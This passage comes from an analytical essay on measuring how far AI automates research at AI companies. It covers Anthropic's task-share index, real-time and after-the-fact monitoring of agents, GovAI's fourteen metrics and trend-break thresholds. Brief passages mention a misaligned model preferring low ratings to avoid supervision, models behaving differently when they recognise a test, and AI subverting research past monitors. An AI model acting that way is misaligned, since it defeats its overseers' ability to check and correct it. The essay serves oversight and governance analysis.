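Weighting by agents' time errs in the other direction. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. A company could avoid both distortions by weighting each task by the hours people spent on it in a fixed year before AI did much of the work, but tasks that appeared later would then have no weight.

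The share also depends on how a company divides up its tasks. If AI leads two of ten equally weighted tasks, its share is 20%. Splitting one of those two into five smaller tasks raises the share to 43%, because AI now leads six of 14. Splitting a task that people lead into five instead lowers the share from 20% to 14%. Epoch splits a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. This rule makes the task list more informative but leaves a lot of discretion to whoever maintains the list.

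The list also has to change as the work changes. Wilmers and colleagues find that Anthropic's employees now do "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to see what the agents are doing. Adding these tasks to the list would lower Claude's share even if Claude still led every task it had led before. Other tasks may disappear. Epoch gives the example of writing a memo about the main findings, which AI systems might not need if they can share results another way.

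A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. This objection is strong for comparisons over several years but weaker for Anthropic's six-month comparison, since a few new or vanished task types could hardly explain a rise from under 1% to 26%.

### Claude as its own judge

Claude both investigates and rates the tasks, so the two steps may share the same errors. A small change in the judge's strictness would also matter, because most of the work is at level 3, just below the cutoff for counting toward Claude's share. If the judge moved one in five of those tasks up a level, that share would rise from 26% to about 39% without any change in the research. A company that upgrades its judge between measurements therefore has to rate the old tasks again with the new judge.

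According to Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the publication, outsiders could verify the index only if companies used a common method and a third party or another company's model checked the judge. A simpler test would be to have the people who did the work rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

These checks would matter more if the ratings ever triggered safeguards, because the company would then have a reason to prefer low ratings, and so might a misaligned model trying to avoid closer supervision.

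### How far code can run ahead of research

Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In August, the share of work that Claude led was less than a third as large. The gap was even wider in February, when Claude led under 1% of the research, although AI already wrote most of the company's code in late 2025.

Both figures can be right because they measure different things. If a person plans a change, gives Claude step-by-step instructions and corrects its mistakes, Claude may write all of the final code without having led the task. Writing code is also only one research task, and AI automated it early.

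A threshold based on the share of code AI writes would therefore trigger very early. Anthropic would have crossed a 50% threshold at least ten months before the November finding. At that time, Amodei thought AI was making work only about 5% faster. Google would also have crossed it, because AI writes most of its production code, but the company reports no significant acceleration.

The share of code that AI writes also becomes less informative as it rises. Above 90%, it has little room to grow, even if humans still do most of the rest of the research. Meanwhile, other tasks start to limit progress. The Decoder reports that human code review had already become a new bottleneck at Anthropic.

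### Why a high share need not mean fast progress

The share that Claude leads is a better measure than the code share because it covers the whole research process, but it does not measure speed. Suppose the percentages refer to labour time, the 26% of work that Claude leads goes ten times as fast as when people did it, and 10% of the work has not sped up at all. By the bottleneck formula, the overall speedup then depends mostly on the 64% where Claude collaborates. Research labour speeds up about 1.5-fold if those tasks go 1.2 times as fast as before, and almost threefold if they go three times as fast.

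The same index value could therefore reflect either a modest gain or a large one. The work that Claude leads could, on its own, speed up labour by at most 1.35 times, even if Claude did it instantly. To estimate its overall speed-up, a company would also have to measure how long the collaborative tasks take now and how long they took before.

OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, contribute code faster and run more experiments. OpenAI expects that overall progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics" because research has many potential bottlenecks, but it still thinks the agents are meaningfully accelerating its work.

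### Whether people can still supervise

Anthropic published two other measurements with the index. One concerns its oversight of AI agents, about 30,000 of which were active at once on its most heavily used internal platform. Park reports that monitoring covered 100% of agents' actions in August. IT之家 describes two layers of monitoring. A real-time system checks actions before agents carry them out, and that month it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 20,000. A second system examines completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. The most urgent of these, around 50, go to a person.

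These figures help to interpret the word "leads", though they do not show whether AI is speeding up research. At level 4, a person is supposed to supervise, correct and approve the AI's work. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. If people approve work they have not read, the task is autonomous in practice, but a judge who looks at the official procedure would still rate it at level 4. The measured share of tasks at level 5 could therefore stay at zero long after people had stopped checking the work.

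Full coverage also does not show that monitoring works, because a monitor can examine every action and still miss most of the dangerous ones. For outsiders to judge this, Anthropic would have to publish how often its monitors catch misbehaviour that testers have planted. Park lists these detection rates, along with independent attack exercises, among the evidence that outsiders need.

In the week from 13 to 20 July, safety research used 6% of the computing power that Anthropic devoted to AI research and development, but 12% of the computing power used in the AI-led part of that work. Measured by computing power, AI therefore led about twice as large a share of safety research as of other research. IT之家 reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research often needs less computing power than training frontier models, so the 6% does not represent the company's whole safety effort.

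One week's figures cannot show a trend. If Anthropic published them regularly and separated experiments from training runs, the figures could help settle Tadepalli's objection that extra chips for experiments explain much of the company's acceleration. They would also show whether the company was giving its agents a growing share of its chips, which would itself be a sign of automation.

### Whether the index gave early warning

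Claude's share began rising from under 1% about nine months before Anthropic declared in November that the doubling threshold had been met. The August figure became public about eight weeks before that finding. Anthropic would have crossed a 10% threshold, had one existed, between April and early July, depending on whether the share rose steadily or accelerated. The warning would have come four to seven months before the finding.

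Nobody could have acted on the February figure at the time. Anthropic built its task list from July records, so it presumably calculated the figure afterwards. The list may also represent July's work better than February's, since it omits any tasks that had disappeared in between.

It is less clear that the share rises before progress speeds up. METR dates the start of Anthropic's faster progress to about October 2025. Four months later, Claude still led less than 1% of the work. If the pace jumped in October and stayed at the higher level, the share rose only after progress sped up. But METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part at first, so the share may still have risen before AI became the main cause.

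In August, when Claude led about a quarter of the work, METR already considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had doubled the pace of progress. A threshold of 25% might therefore have triggered at about the same time as the doubling, giving little warning, and a threshold of 50% could easily have triggered too late. AI could double the pace while leading only a quarter of the work because much of the gain comes from collaborative tasks.

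The share of work at level 3 or above might have been a better leading indicator, since AI usually collaborates on a task before it leads it. But by August that share exceeded 90%, so it had little room left to rise. A company could watch the lower level first and switch to the higher one later, as long as it chose the threshold values for both in advance.

### Fourteen metrics from GovAI

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposed 14 metrics six months before Anthropic's publication. Some measure what models can do and others record what happens to staff, spending and oversight when a company uses those models, but none is a task share like Anthropic's.

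| Metric | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of research skills | A capable model before staff rely on it | Vague goals, long projects and coordination |
| Trials of AI, people and mixed teams | The point at which people stop improving the results | Slow changes, because participants differ between trials |
| Exercises in which AI tries to subvert research | Weak monitoring | Whether AI would do this unprompted |
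| Misalignment tests | A growing need for oversight | Bad behaviour by models that recognise a test |
| Computing power needed for a given score | Faster progress in algorithms | The cause of the progress |
| Staff surveys | Gains that differ between tasks or teams | Errors in people's estimates of their own speed |
| AI's role in major decisions | Automation of judgement | Influence that staff do not notice |
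| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing the work to checking it | How much agents achieve unattended |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Review that no longer works | Defects nobody has found |
| Incidents of AI subverting research | Misbehaviour in real work | Incidents nobody has detected |
| Number and performance of researchers | Replacement of staff | Automation at a company that keeps hiring |
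| How the company divides its computing power | A shift towards running agents | Better agents on the same chips |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Machines replacing labour | Changes due only to wages or chip prices |
| What AI may do without approval | Removal of human checks | Approvals that people give without reading |

The list of permissions is especially useful for detecting piecemeal automation, because a dated record would show when a laboratory removed a human check, a change that assessing one model at a time would miss.

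Headcount is among the easiest measures to collect, but it would be a poor signal at a growing company. A breakdown by seniority is more informative. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior positions have made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring as agents do more of the work. This is some evidence that a junior researcher's job could shrink without a model replacing the researcher, though they do not show that agents caused the whole change.

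Chan and colleagues do not expect any one metric to be enough. For example, if AI took part in more major decisions while defects in its work also became more common, the combination would be more worrying than either trend alone. But 14 metrics are hard to turn into a threshold, because some would rise while others stayed flat, and the company would have to judge what they meant together.

Companies have begun to collect several measures of AI's role in research. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (November 2026) covers how researchers divide their time, how they see AI's contribution, and how agent use compares with the cost of human labour. For data that companies consider too sensitive to publish, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly released only as industry totals. Totals would protect each company's secrets but could hide a single laboratory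 moving much faster than the rest.

### Looking for a break in the trend

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They ignore tasks and call for a common minimum threshold with a shared way of measuring it, so that outsiders can compare and audit companies. They argue that without one, a company with a weak or hard-to-verify trigger pressures its rivals to adopt similar triggers. Companies could still set stricter thresholds of their own.

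For cyberattacks, they calculate expected harm. They do not do so for automated research, because it could worsen many dangers and is not tied to one route to harm. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Quantify AI progress.
2. Determine the baseline trend in its rate.
3. Determine whether a model breaks that trend.

They say the resulting threshold covers all three companies' wording. It suits the acceleration tests, but it would miss a laboratory that automated all its research without speeding up, a case that only a substitution test could detect.

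Whether such a procedure can detect a gradual change depends on the second step. Suppose a laboratory's index normally rises by 15 points a year, and a model counts as a break if it scores five points above the old trend. If the pace doubles overnight, models reach that margin after four months. If it doubles gradually over two years, they reach it after about 14 months, when the pace is already about 1.6 times the old one. The procedure detects both changes, but the gradual one takes more than three times as long.

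If the assessor instead redraws the line before each assessment, using the past year's models, the baseline drifts. In the gradual case, each new model, released three months after the line was redrawn, would score only about 1.8 points above it. None would count as a break, however long the acceleration continued. The procedure therefore needs a baseline from a fixed period.

A single jump, like the one at Claude Mythos Preview, could also cause a false alarm, so an assessor should wait for several models before treating a break as an acceleration, which delays detection further.

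A real acceleration also need not come from automation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best scores on its index to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. A common threshold set at 1.9 times the old pace would have been met then, even though AI agents contributed little to the acceleration. Epoch's data include a model from November 2025, 19 months after the acceleration began, though an earlier analysis might also have found it.

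The procedure measures the speed of progress whatever its cause, which is an advantage for some purposes. Safeguards can fall behind fast progress whether it comes from AI, chips or a new training method, and a regulator who only has to show that progress is faster doesn't have to settle how much of it is due to AI. But the procedure cannot detect that AI is building its own successors if progress continues at an ordinary pace. The share of research tasks that AI performs can reveal this, so the two measures are more useful together.

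### Tying safeguards to a task share

None of the three companies has tied a safeguard to the share of research tasks that AI performs. Bodkin and colleagues pointed out this gap at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google's two research thresholds do not mention such a share either. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That goal is not a threshold in OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be below High in the same month.

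Anthropic's policy leaves room for a threshold based on the share of research tasks that AI performs, since it acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. But a company that controls the task list, the weight given to each task and the judge can change the result without changing its research. It could also keep a person nominally in charge of each task, which would lower the measured share and waste the person's time without making anything safer.

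A limit on the share could also discourage automation that reduces risk. AI leads more of Anthropic's safety research than of its other research, at least when measured by computing power, so a cap on AI-led work might restrict safety research first. A cap would also ignore how carefully people review the work. Chan and colleagues mention that policymakers may have to decide whether to require minimum levels of human involvement in AI research. Such a law would face the same problems, because it is much easier to require a person's approval than to make sure they understand what they are approving.

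These objections are strongest against an expensive safeguard, such as a halt in development. They are much weaker if reaching, say, 10% only obliges a company to let outsiders check its ratings, test its monitoring and measure its progress more often. A false alarm would do little harm, and outside checks would make the figure harder to manipulate. To keep the trigger meaningful, the company would have to set the task list and weights in advance and, whenever it changed them, publish results under both the old and new versions.
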